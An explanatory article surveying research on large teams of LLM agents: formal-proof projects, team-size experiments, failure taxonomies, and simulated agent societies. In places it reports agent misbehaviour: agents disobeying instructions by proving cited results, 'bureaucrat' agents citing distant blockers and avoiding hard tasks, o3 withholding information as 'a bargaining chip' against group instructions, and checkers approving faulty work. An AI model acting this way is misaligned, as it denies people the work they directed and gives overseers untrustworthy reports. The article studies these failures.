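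Extra agents can slow a project down, as happened in the merge queue. While a change waited, other changes could make it incompatible with the rest of the code, and its agent then had to revise it and rejoin the queue. Agents whose changes kept failing gave up and reported new issues. The system then started more maintainers for those issues, and their changes made the queue longer.

Lean could not catch every mistake, because a proof about a wrong definition can still be correct. Agents defined one basic object three times in different chapters, and the shared definition meant to replace these became a fourth. These definitions were equivalent, but for a more complicated object, the Bender–Knuth involution, two groups of agents wrote different definitions that were both wrong. Agents proved the lemmas that happened to hold for a wrong definition and left comments and counterexamples for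 those that didn't, but none of them traced the problem through the whole project. The researchers checked important definitions by hand and acknowledge that some may still not match the book.

Agents also tried to prove results that the book only cites, such as a formula for counting the ways to cover a board with dominoes, despite instructions not to. Once one agent had written such a result as a statement in Lean, others treated it like any other statement that needed a proof.

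Strict rules had a different drawback. When agents had to document exactly what was blocking them, some became what Gloeckle and colleagues call "LLM bureaucrats", who explained at length why a distant issue prevented them from working. Looser rules led to more initiative but also more duplicated work. The researchers recommend giving agents more freedom early in a project and tightening the rules towards the end. Agents in large teams can also be cautious without strict rules, as Cursor's agents were when they had equal status and very little structure and avoided hard tasks.

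### Fermat's Last Theorem, twice

In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote a Lean version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using about six billion output tokens. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2, and Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. The agents' version has 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean.

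Several earlier attempts had failed. Anthropic reports that the agents made some progress at first but soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The agents also duplicated work, according to *Prove2Me* (2026), a page by DAPLab, the Columbia University laboratory involved in the project.

Prove2Me, a platform developed at Columbia, changed how agents share the plan. Its graph links each statement to the smaller statements from which it follows. Any agent can split a statement into parts, and any other agent can look up which parts are ready to prove. Every statement and every proof has its own file, so agents rarely need to edit the same one. This prevents most conflicts of the kind that Cursor put a great deal of effort into resolving.

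According to Anthropic's timeline of the run, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, other agents usually checked that a statement was true as written before work on its proof began. This caught several false statements early. People wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem, though a researcher sometimes told the agents what to do first.

According to the timeline, the agents proved about 2,100 theorems in the first two days, more than 10,000 by the sixth, and about 30,300 by the end. The rate rose from about 1,000 a day in the first two days to about 4,000 a day in the last five. Each finished theorem may have made others easier to prove. Later theorems may also have been smaller, or more of them may have been ready to work on at the same time.

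Lean and two external programs checked the finished proof. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads a human project with the same goal, called it an extraordinary achievement. But he also says in The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. The agents followed a known proof and adapted 106 files from earlier human projects, so they had a much clearer plan to divide up than researchers have when nobody knows how to prove a result.

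Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes a second run with 1,000 agents:

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Model | An internal model roughly comparable to Fable 5.1 | An early version of Fable 5.2 |
| Coordination | Prove2Me, with some direction from a researcher | One lead, 999 helpers and a shared database |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
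| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million |

Anthropic told the lead to divide the work and the helpers to expect tasks from it, but let the agents organise the rest themselves. The agents used the database to claim tasks, share notes and record finished work. Such databases are built to accept many changes at once, so the agents did not have to queue for one shared file as Cursor's first team had. The software reminded the lead 19 times how much time was left and encouraged it to keep going.

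When agents shared a single machine, its hardware reached its limits at about 100 agents. Anthropic had to stop or restart more than half of the 100-agent runs because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. In the 1,000-agent run, each agent therefore had its own small virtual machine.

The second run was about nine times as fast, but it differed in more than the number of agents. It used a newer model, and its agents started with 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved. They were also given a list of 60 statements (the theorem and 59 milestones toward it), the definitions used in those statements, and a one-sentence sketch of the route. Choosing good definitions and intermediate goals is a large part of a project like this, as the textbook agents' trouble with definitions showed.

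The second team was about nine times as fast because it needed a third as many tokens and produced them about three times as fast. Adding agents does not by itself make a proof shorter, so the saving in tokens probably came mainly from the newer model and the head start. The extra agents could then account for a speed-up of about three, although the second team had at least ten times as many agents. If the first team had 50 agents, tripling the output with 1,000 corresponds to a parallelization exponent of about 0.37. This estimate is crude because 50 is a guess and tokens are not the same as progress. The newer model also generates text up to 30% faster, so the extra agents' contribution may be even smaller.

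The second run was probably also cheaper. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) lists prices of $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5.1 and $40 for Fable 5.2. At those prices, the output would cost about $300,000 in the first run and $80,000 in the second. Input tokens could add much more, since output accounted for only $14,000 of the estimated $100,000 cost of the textbook project.

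Martin calls the second run a toy experiment, but it also serves as advertising. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the new models, lists the proof among their achievements. Companies have little reason to announce failed runs, so such examples cannot show how often teams of this size succeed. The proof is still trustworthy regardless of who publishes it, because Lean checked it.

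Another demonstration from the same launch has no comparable check. *Claude Fable 5又炸到谁了？* (余, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, describes an Anthropic video in which Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days. Starting from an empty folder, they wrote an operating system that runs on a laptop, with its own kernel, drivers, windows and installer. The video is evidence that the system starts, but not that it is reliable or that building it required 1,000 agents.

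### Changing the size of the team

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment that varied the number of agents. Teams of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to create a browser-based text fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and each team shared a forum and a code repository. Anthropic tested five Claude models.

Larger teams merged a smaller share of their proposed changes into the game. The drop was steep for the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Teams of 80 agents opened 876 pull requests with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6, and most were still open at the end. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because their agents seldom worked on the same files. Only Sonnet 5 had both a high share of merged changes and a substantial amount of shared code.

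Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, whereas separating planners from workers had helped Cursor a great deal. A title alone does not give an agent a way to divide a game into parts that fit together. The agents also had no test suite to check whether the game was any good, and every team's game was bad. The interfaces were incomprehensible, and the games did not run at a speed suited to human players. Merging more changes therefore did not mean making a better game, and the experiment cannot be used to tell which team size was best.

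Searching for security flaws suits large teams better, because one agent's failure to find a flaw doesn't spoil another's work. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 open-source projects together, sharing a forum and reviewing one another's findings. With Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each told to search a particular part of the code, found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens.

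Much of this difference came from where the agents looked. About half of the flaws the team found were outside the directories that the independent agents were told to search. Within those directories, both methods used a similar number of tokens per flaw. Cooperation may still have been useful, because the team built its own tools, its members specialised in different kinds of flaw, and only 12 flaws turned up in both searches. The team also found new flaws at a roughly constant rate throughout its run.

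## What analyses of failed runs show

The large projects had duplicated work, wrong definitions and merge conflicts, but a handful of projects is too few to show how common such problems are. Researchers have therefore labelled what went wrong in thousands of transcripts of agent teams. Others have run experiments that isolate one possible cause, such as a lost message or an agent that doesn't share its information.

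### How researchers build a failure taxonomy

A failure taxonomy is a list of defined categories for what can go wrong. Researchers often start without any categories and read transcripts, describing each problem in their own words and grouping similar descriptions until new transcripts add no new groups. Social scientists call this grounded theory. The researchers then define each category, and several people label the same transcripts separately to check whether they apply the definitions the same way.

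The usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people check 100 transcripts for repeated steps. Each finds them in 20 transcripts, and 15 of these are the same. They disagree on 10 transcripts, so their observed agreement is 90%. Two people who each marked 20 transcripts at random would agree on an average of 68 of the 100 (0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68). Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.69, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

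Annotators often agree poorly at first. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), kappa, a measure of agreement, began at about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because of borderline cases. A later check with a newly trained annotator gave values between 0.61 and 0.79. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts had a kappa of 0.40 on one of the four things they labelled, but an automated judge reached 0.71 against their majority label.

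People who agree on how to label errors can also still miss some. For *MASIF* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled errors in agent transcripts, and two people then audited 45 of the transcripts. Between them, they found 21 errors the model had missed, but only five of these were found by both.

### Fourteen failure modes

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, developed a taxonomy called MAST, which many later papers use. Three annotators reached a kappa of 0.88, and a language model reached 0.77 against human labels. The latest version covers 1,642 traces from seven systems, including ChatDev, which imitates a software company, and AG2, which the researchers used for mathematics problems. These are the 14 failure modes and their shares of all the failures found:

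| Group | Failure mode | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44%) | Repeating steps already completed | 15.7% |
| | Not knowing when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% |
| | Losing the conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Disobeying the assigned role | 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents (32%) | Acting against one's own stated reasoning | 13.2% |
| | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
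| | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| Verification (24%) | Checking the result incorrectly | 9.1% |
| | Checking too little or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Stopping too early | 6.2% |

The group names can mislead, because almost two thirds of the misalignment group consists of two failure modes that don't require teammates: acting against one's own reasoning and drifting away from the task. Withholding information and ignoring another agent's input, which require a team, account for less than 3% of all failures. The shares also depend on the sample. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the three groups made up 42%, 37% and 21% of failures in an earlier version with just over 200 traces.

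Cemri and colleagues then tried to fix some of the failures without changing the model. In ChatDev, clearer role instructions raised the success rate on a set of programming tasks from 25.0% to 34.4%. A new workflow that let agents repeat their work until a reviewing agent approved it raised the rate to 40.6%. These are 8, 11 and 13 successes in 32 tasks, so the gains are uncertain. In AG2, better prompts added about five percentage points. The design of a system seems to affect its success rate, but the improved ChatDev still failed most of its tasks.

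Failed runs alone cannot show which errors caused the failures, because the same errors may be just as common in successful runs. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) used MAST to compare failed and successful runs. With GPT-OSS-120B, agents wrongly approved faulty work in 94% of failed runs, but also in 50% of successful ones. With Gemini-3-Flash, the figures were 66% and 14%. Failed runs alone also cannot show how often teams fail, or whether a single agent would have failed on the same tasks.

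### Debates that end with a wrong answer

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 7,300 debates with teams of three, five or seven agents, using open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. The questions covered medicine, finance, ethics, programming and other subjects. Most debates followed the usual procedure, with up to five rounds. The taxonomy is based on the 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong answer.

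A language model summarised each failed debate and suggested labels, which software and people sorted into six groups. When people described the errors in 200 debates without seeing the labels or groups, 93% of their descriptions fitted one of the labels. Recovery failures, in which a team failed to fix an error or keep a correction, occurred in 94.9% of the failed debates. Consensus failures, such as agreeing before anyone had checked the answer, occurred in 83.4%.

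For comparison, Pitre and colleagues labelled 500 debates that ended with the right answer. At least one error appeared in 91.2% of them. These are the shares of debates with each kind of error, leaving out programming tasks:

| Kind of error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery | 37% | 94% |
| Consensus | 51% | 93% |
| Coordination, such as a moderator choosing badly | 14% | 53% |
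| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Communication, such as weak challenges | 35% | 18% |

Pitre and colleagues conclude that successful teams make as many reasoning mistakes as failed ones but recover from them. This is partly true by definition, since a team that made a mistake and still ended with the right answer must have recovered. The two groups were also labelled differently, because the model labelling failed debates was given the outcome and had to explain the failure, while the model labelling successful ones was not given the outcome.

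The main analysis found premature consensus in 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones, but a fairer comparison found almost no difference. To train an early-warning system, Pitre and colleagues collected 152 pairs of debates, each pair on the same question with one right and one wrong outcome. A model that did not know the outcomes found premature consensus in 134 of the 304 debates, split almost evenly between right and wrong ones. Much of the original gap may therefore come from harder questions in the failed debates and from how the debates were labelled.

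### From early agreement to an ignored correction

The number of errors peaked in the second round, when agents first read one another's answers. Reasoning errors became less common and consensus errors more common, and later rounds contained more failed corrections. The procedure explains part of this pattern, because agents can hardly follow the majority before they have seen its answers. Debates that ended after one round were right 82% of the time, compared with 46% for longer debates. However, the longer debates probably had harder questions, because the standard procedure stopped as soon as all agents agreed.

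An invented debate about the booklet task shows how one consensus error can lead to another. Five agents look for the cheapest print shop. Three name shop A in the first round, and two name shop B. In the second round, one of the two shows premature consensus by switching to A because most of the others chose it, without checking the delivery charges. In the third round, the last agent points out that B delivers free above 400 copies, which makes it cheaper. The other four keep their answer despite this correction because they all agree, and the moderator chooses A.

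Pitre and colleagues found that in 16.5% of debates where agents reached consensus prematurely, the agents later ignored a correction. This was 1.62 times the rate in comparable debates without premature consensus, which implies a rate of about 10% in those debates. The sequence does not prove that either error causes the other, because the reverse order also occurred more often than expected and a hard question could produce both errors.

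Teams of seven agents did not fail significantly less often than teams of three on the same questions. The larger teams made fewer reasoning errors but more often overruled agents that had started with the right answer. When a minority started with the right answer, it prevailed 41% of the time in teams of three and 12% of the time in teams of seven. The larger teams also included additional models, so the result does not simply reflect more copies of one model.

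Letting agents retrieve relevant text made a much larger difference, reducing the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require linking several facts.

### Messages that arrive incomplete

Kim and colleagues calculated their error amplification factors from errors that occurred naturally. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced errors deliberately by removing, delaying or altering messages between agents. They ran 100 tasks, including software repair and web shopping, each with and without these errors. Typically, a worker agent gathered evidence, another agent checked it, and a third made the decision.

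Of 15,882 faults that reached their target, 89.4% affected the team's later work and 80.2% ended in failure, though some of those tasks would have failed anyway. Zhou and colleagues call a failure silent if the team carried on without any immediate sign of trouble. Among failures with complete records, 20.7% were silent, but the share varied widely:

| Fault | Silent share of failures |
|---|---|
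| Message readable, but required evidence missing | 76.2% |
| Content altered | 26.3% |
| Old message delivered again | 10.0% |
| Request lost | 2.3% |
| Evidence lost or past its deadline | 0% |

A lost message often stops the work, but an incomplete message looks normal. In one run, the checking agent approved a message that lacked three required pieces of evidence. The team's final answer was correct, but the run counted as a failure because the evidence was incomplete. The failure rates are therefore higher than the rates of wrong answers.

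Teams succeeded in about 3% of faulty runs when messages had a single route, whether the agents worked in a chain or under a supervisor. When a second route carried the worker's evidence directly to the deciding agent, the success rate rose to 53.0%. This advantage nearly disappeared when the fault occurred before the routes separated, because both routes then carried the same incomplete information.

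Different faults also needed different protection. In a separate test, resending lost messages and blocking duplicates fixed 68% of the failures, while checking the evidence and refetching anything missing fixed the other 32%. Neither method could help when the same fault affected every available route. Because Zhou and colleagues introduced the faults themselves, the experiment shows how much damage such faults do but not how often they occur in practice.

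### Working together on half a map

A team can also fail when every message arrives, because the agents don't understand one another. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) tested this with six-by-six mazes. They made two copies of each maze and hid about half the squares on each, so that the copies together showed the whole maze. An agent working alone received both copies. In the paired test, two agents running the same model received one copy each and had to agree on every move.

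The score is the share of the shortest path that the agents covered. If the shortest path has eight steps and the agents stop two steps from the goal, they score 0.75. Nearly all of the 32 models did worse in pairs than alone. Pairs of OpenAI's o3 scored 0.88, pairs of GPT-4.1 scored 0.55, and pairs of GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.39. The paired test had stricter rules that let agents make only one move at a time, so some of the loss may come from the longer procedure.

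Many pairs had trouble agreeing on how to describe the maze. In one conversation between two copies of Grok 3, one agent gave the row first and the other gave the column first. The start and goal were on the diagonal, so their coordinates were the same in either order and did not reveal the mistake.

A mixed pair of o3 and GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. o3 usually opened by explaining its coordinates and listing every square it could see, but it tended to copy the vaguer style of a partner that spoke first. A single opening message from o3 substantially improved the results of two weaker agents, even though o3 had seen only half of the maze. Replacing a weak agent with o3 later in the conversation helped less.

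### Agents that don't share

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, agents had an easier communication problem. A public directory listed which of ten agents held each of 100 pieces of information. Each task required four pieces, and an agent that shared a piece kept its own copy. The instructions told all agents to maximise the group's total revenue. Sharing carried no penalty and earned the sender nothing.

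To separate willingness from skill, the researchers automated one half of the exchange at a time. When software requested every missing piece, the agents mainly had to decide whether to share. When software answered every request, they had to request the right pieces and submit finished tasks. These are the results as percentages of what perfect play would achieve:

| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Sharing automated |
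|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

o3 could do the task almost perfectly when the software shared information for it, which suggests that it was unwilling to share. About 39% of its private reasoning notes mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage, and one called a piece "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had no such notes.

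The test separates willingness from skill less cleanly for o3-mini. Its agents answered 95% of requests when nothing was automated, but their score fell from 50% to 17% when software made the requests. Agents that shared so readily probably did not become unwilling, so there may have been more automatic requests than they could handle.

Giving agents a bonus of a tenth of a task's value for each piece they shared nearly tripled o3's output. Telling them instead to request what they needed, share when asked and submit at once raised o3's output by 83%. The same instructions doubled GPT-5 mini's output, a larger gain than it got from the bonus. Much of the agents' apparent unwillingness to share may therefore come from not treating sharing as part of their instructions.

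### Which failures better models may remove

Failures caused by the base model's weaknesses are the most likely to become less common. In *MASLab* (2025), a small Qwen model had to use a fixed format to list the agents to recruit. On a set of mathematics problems, format errors caused 57% of the team's failures. A stronger model would probably make few such errors, and software can also enforce the format. The misunderstandings in the maze experiment may become less common too, since models that reason at length generally did better in pairs.

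Some failures can be fixed by changing a team's design, without a better model. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), repeated steps, lost conversation history and restarted conversations occur in teams whose agents share one process, but not when each agent keeps its own context. These three problems make up about 21% of the failures that Cemri and colleagues counted. However, separate contexts create other problems, such as an agent never discovering that another agent has a skill it needs.

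Cemri and colleagues suspect that better models alone won't be enough. The message experiment by Zhou and colleagues supports this for missing information. Changing the model rescued at most 4.5% of failed runs, while adding the second route rescued 19% to 27%. But the experiment compared only DeepSeek V4 Flash and two smaller Qwen models. A more capable agent might notice the missing evidence and ask for it again, provided an intact copy exists.

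Premature consensus and ignored corrections may persist more than other failures as models improve. Pitre and colleagues found no significant difference in either problem between the models they compared, though these did not include frontier models. Better models will make fewer mistakes for a team to agree on, but copies of the same model will still tend to make the same mistakes.

More capable models are not necessarily more willing to share. The weaker o3-mini completed three times as many tasks as o3, and general ability did not predict output across the eight models in the experiment. Eight models are too few to rule out a relationship, and all date from 2025. Developers can change how willingly models share through training or clearer instructions, without waiting for a more capable model.

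## Simulated societies of hundreds to a million agents

Researchers have also built groups far larger than any coding team, in which agents live in a simulated town, use a copy of a social network, or choose between two words. Most of these simulations are meant to study human behaviour, but they are also the best evidence on communication and agreement among thousands of agents.

### How a simulated society runs

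A simulated society is a program that repeatedly picks some agents, shows each of them part of a shared world, prompts a language model to choose each agent's next action, and updates the world with the results.

A language model retains nothing between calls, so software has to supply each agent's past. In *Generative Agents* (2023), the software records all of an agent's experiences in ordinary language. The model sometimes combines several memories into a more general conclusion, called a reflection. Before the agent acts, the software retrieves relevant memories and reflections, and the model uses them to plan. For example, an agent that has spent several evenings painting might conclude that it cares about art, and later decide to visit an exhibition.

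*OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulator of social networks. Its agents share a database of users, posts, comments and who follows whom. A recommendation system modelled on that of X or Reddit chooses which posts each agent sees. The agent then picks one of 21 actions, such as liking a post, following someone or doing nothing. Each time step represents three minutes.

Calling a model for every agent at every step would be very expensive, so large simulations make fewer calls. In OASIS, each agent has 24 probabilities of being active, one for each hour of the day. If the average probability were 1%, a step with a million agents would activate about 10,000 of them. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), not every action in OASIS calls a model, and designers have to trade the number of agents against computing,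 run time and accuracy. Another simulator, AgentTorch, reached 8.4 million agents by asking the model about types of people, such as an age group, instead of about each person. A simulation can therefore involve much less reasoning than its number of agents suggests.

### From 25 agents to a million

The largest simulations grew quickly, but they mainly measured social behaviour:

| System | Agents | Shared world | What researchers studied |
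|---|---|---|---|
| Generative Agents (2023) | 25 | A small town | Whether the agents' behaviour was believable |
| Project Sid (2024) | 10 to over 1,000 | The game Minecraft | Specialised roles, collective rules, and the spread of culture and religion |
| AgentSociety (2025) | Over 10,000 | A city | Human social behaviour, such as polarisation |
| OASIS (2024) | Up to 1 million | Copies of X and Reddit | The spread of rumours, polarisation and herd behaviour |

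In *Project Sid* (2024), from the company Altera, agents took on specialised roles that no one had assigned them, and they followed and changed collective rules. This shows that a division of labour can arise in a large group, but it doesn't show that a large group gets more done per agent than a small one.

Yang and colleagues tested OASIS against 198 real cases of posts spreading on Twitter, each involving 100 to 700 users. OASIS reproduced the general trends, although its agents went along with the group more readily than people do. They also varied the number of agents, mostly between hundreds and tens of thousands, and found that larger groups expressed more diverse and more helpful opinions. This is the closest any of these four projects came to showing that a larger society performs better. But more agents will usually produce a wider range of opinions even if they learn nothing from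 one another, and writing helpful comments is different from solving a problem.

### How large a group can agree

*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) describes a simpler experiment, which tests whether agents can agree on a choice that has no right answer. Each group started with half the agents supporting one meaningless option and half supporting another. The software repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it a list of the other agents' choices, and asked which option it supported. The agents had no memory, no reward for agreeing and no instruction to agree. *Science Advances* published the study in August 2026, and news reports described it as an experiment with a thousand agents.

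Let *m* be the difference between the numbers of supporters of the two options, divided by the size of the group. For nearly every model, the probability of choosing the first option followed the same curve:

P(*m*) = ½[tanh(β*m*) + 1]

The majority force β measures how strongly agents follow the majority. Suppose 60% of a group supports the first option, so *m* = 0.2. With β = 1, an agent chooses that option about 60% of the time, so the majority stays about the same size. With β = 3, the agent chooses it 77% of the time, so the majority grows.

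Complete agreement requires a stronger majority force in larger groups. Even when everyone else agrees, an agent picks the other option with a probability of roughly e^(−2β). If *N* agents each choose once, about *N*e^(−2β) of them will deviate. Keeping that number below one requires

β > ½ ln *N*

This threshold rises from 1.7 for 30 agents to 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, β also fell as the group grew, which made agreement harder still. De Marzo and colleagues estimated a group-size limit of about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. The GPT-4 Turbo estimate is uncertain, partly because they timed only one run with 1,000 agents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size they tested. In groups of 50, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never reached agreement in 20 attempts.

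These limits apply to unanimity. If β stayed at 2, a group of more than about 55 agents would rarely be unanimous, but about 98% of its members would still support the same option, which would count as agreement for many practical purposes.

The university's press release on AlphaGalileo, *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, compares the limits with Dunbar's number, the 150 to 200 people with whom a person can supposedly maintain social relationships. The comparison is weak because the agents had no relationships to maintain and only had to read a list and choose a letter.

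*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) repeated the test with newer models and found that the majority force of Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's chat model did not decline as groups grew. Itkin describes all three as having no size limit, but bases this on a weaker criterion, β > 1, which is enough for a lasting majority. DeepSeek's β was about 1.9, so by the stricter criterion its groups would be unanimous only up to about 45 agents.

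Itkin removed the limit with a simple change to the software, which told GPT-4o how many agents supported each option in addition to showing the list. The model's majority force then stopped declining, which suggests that the limit came from how the model read a long list. Yet GPT-4o had no such trouble when Itkin asked only which option was more common, and De Marzo and colleagues had also found no major decline in simple counting tasks. The model can probably find the majority in a long list but does so less reliably when asked for its own opinion.

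### Larger groups become more predictable

In many real groups, nobody can see everyone else's choice. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (preprint October 2025, published August 2026), Flint, Aiello and colleagues studied agents that meet only in pairs. In each meeting, two agents choose between two words, gaining 100 points if they match and losing 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five meetings.

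An agent that chooses between two words and remembers up to five meetings can have only 1,365 different histories. Flint and colleagues therefore queried each model only once per history to get its probability of choosing each word. Simulated agents then looked up these stored probabilities instead of calling the model. A run with 10,000 agents could involve up to 20 million choices, which would have cost far too much if each one had required a model call. In smaller groups, the results closely matched those of agents that called the model directly.

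Groups nearly always settled on one word, and the larger the group, the more predictable that word became. GPT-4o had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but groups of three settled on "African" 60% of the time, groups of ten 72%, groups of 100 98%, and groups of 1,000 essentially always. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. In one case, individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

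A few chance matches early on can decide the outcome in a small group, but in a large group they average out, and small regularities in how the model responds to its history decide the outcome instead. This resembles Condorcet's jury theorem, except that neither word is correct, so larger groups are more predictable but not more accurate.

These results don't contradict the size limits that De Marzo and colleagues found. Flint and colleagues rewarded agents for matching, and counted a group as having agreed once 98% of recent meetings produced a match, so a group could reach agreement despite a few dissenters.

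### Moltbook and the lack of influence

Moltbook, a public social network on which agents post, comment and vote, opened in January 2026 and let researchers study a large society that they had not designed. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) reports about 2.6 million registered agents. But its data, which cover Moltbook's first 12 days, contain posts by only 38,830 accounts and comments by 18,285. Three accounts wrote about a quarter of the 1.8 million comments.

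To test whether agents responded to votes, Li and colleagues turned each post into a vector representing its meaning. They then measured whether the posts an agent wrote next were closer to its most popular posts than to its least popular ones. Agents moved toward their popular posts no more than when the researchers shuffled the votes at random. Commenting on another agent's post also had no measurable effect on what the commenter wrote about afterwards.

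No lasting leaders emerged, and the accounts that attracted the most attention changed from day to day. Li and colleagues also published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential users or notable posts. Only 15 received any comments, and only one received recommendations that referred to real accounts or posts.

The evidence that agents did not influence one another is strong for their choice of topics but weaker for other kinds of influence. An agent could learn a useful fact from a comment without changing what it usually writes about. The researchers removed identical posts that appeared more than 1,000 times, which may have hidden some of the clearest copying. They observed thousands of posts for creating digital tokens, so some practices did spread. And 12 days may be too short for stable leaders or shared habits to develop. Still, Moltbook shows that having millions of accounts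 and comments is not enough to make agents build on one another's work.

Agents in the consensus experiments influenced one another strongly, as did agents in debates, who often gave up right answers to join a majority. The difference from Moltbook is probably that the software in a consensus experiment shows each agent everyone's choice and requires a response, while an agent on Moltbook can ignore nearly everything.

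### Predicting when a mechanism will fail

In August 2026, Wu and Xiao, in *Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies*, proposed a way to predict whether something that works in a small group will still work in a large one. They separate how often information reaches a decision from how much it changes that decision:

*E*(*N*) = Σ *q*(*N*) × Δ(*N*) + interactions

Here *E* is the total effect in a population of *N*, *q* is the share of decisions that the information reaches, and Δ is the information's effect on a decision it reaches. The sum covers every route by which information travels. Researchers can often calculate *q* from the simulation's code and measure Δ by asking a model to make single decisions, before starting a large run.

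If each cheated agent tells only four others, gossip reaches a smaller share of decisions as the population grows. In simulations with simple programmed agents, that share fell from 75% to 1.3% in a population a hundred times larger. When a public record replaced private messages, the share stayed near 93%, and cheating still had consequences.

The population at which gossip stopped working was proportional to the number of agents told multiplied by how long they remembered. Doubling either one therefore doubles that population. This rule held when agents could store any number of reports. It failed in an earlier design that limited them to 20, probably because new reports pushed out old ones.

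Wu and Xiao then used language models in a game where agents decide whether to give to a partner. With eight agents, gossip about one programmed cheat led to ten refusals to give. With 64 agents, the gossip didn't figure in any of 945 decisions. The agents in the larger group never heard about the cheating, though they were no less willing to punish it. A community of research agents could lose useful findings in the same way if its agents shared them only in private messages.

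The wording of a report also mattered. When agents read how many participants had complained about a partner, the stated size of the population made a detectable difference only if the report also gave the percentage. The way the same facts are described can therefore determine whether a mechanism seems to depend on group size.

The method's record is mixed. It correctly predicted all 20 results of an existing simulation program, but because that program had no randomness, the match mainly confirms the calculations. In another published model, it predicted failure at less than half the population at which failure actually occurred. A prediction that one language model would ignore population size failed every criterion. Wu and Xiao recorded their predictions before running the tests but did not register them independently.

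### Replacing agents with formulas

Itkin asks whether simulating a large society requires language models. The method asks a model a few hundred to a few thousand questions, fits a formula with 2 to 12 parameters to its answers, and uses that formula to compute every agent's decisions. A laptop can then simulate a society of almost any size.

This works best when all agents respond to the same information, such as the inflation rate. Individual differences average out, and the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of agents. It works less well when agents respond to their own community or neighbours, because a single average no longer describes what they see. The error may then stop shrinking as more agents are added.

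One test used EconAgent, a simulated economy in which each household decides every month whether to work and how much to spend. In the original simulation, which used GPT, unemployment and inflation had a correlation of −0.62. A formula fitted to a DeepSeek model's decisions gave −0.67, and collecting those decisions cost less than a dollar. Formulas fitted to related models gave −0.78 and −0.84, so the exact value depends on the model.

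EconAgent's other well-known result, a realistic link between unemployment and economic output, does not require intelligent behaviour. The link was even stronger when households tossed a coin to decide whether to work, because the simulation calculates output almost directly from the number of people working. A large simulated society can therefore look realistic for reasons unrelated to its agents' reasoning.

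The formulas reproduce averages, which most of these simulations study. In research, one agent's unusual idea or correct proof can matter more than what all the others do, and a formula for typical behaviour would leave it out. The formulas' success helps social scientists, who can run simulations with less compute, but it also means that we can learn little from these societies about how well many capable agents would solve a hard problem.

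### Whether agreement makes a group right

De Marzo told Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, that the results show "a basic ingredient is in place", but not that agents can work together on complex tasks. The same ingredient can do harm when there is a right answer. In a follow-up study mentioned in the university's press release, agents that behaved well individually unanimously made wrong decisions in groups.

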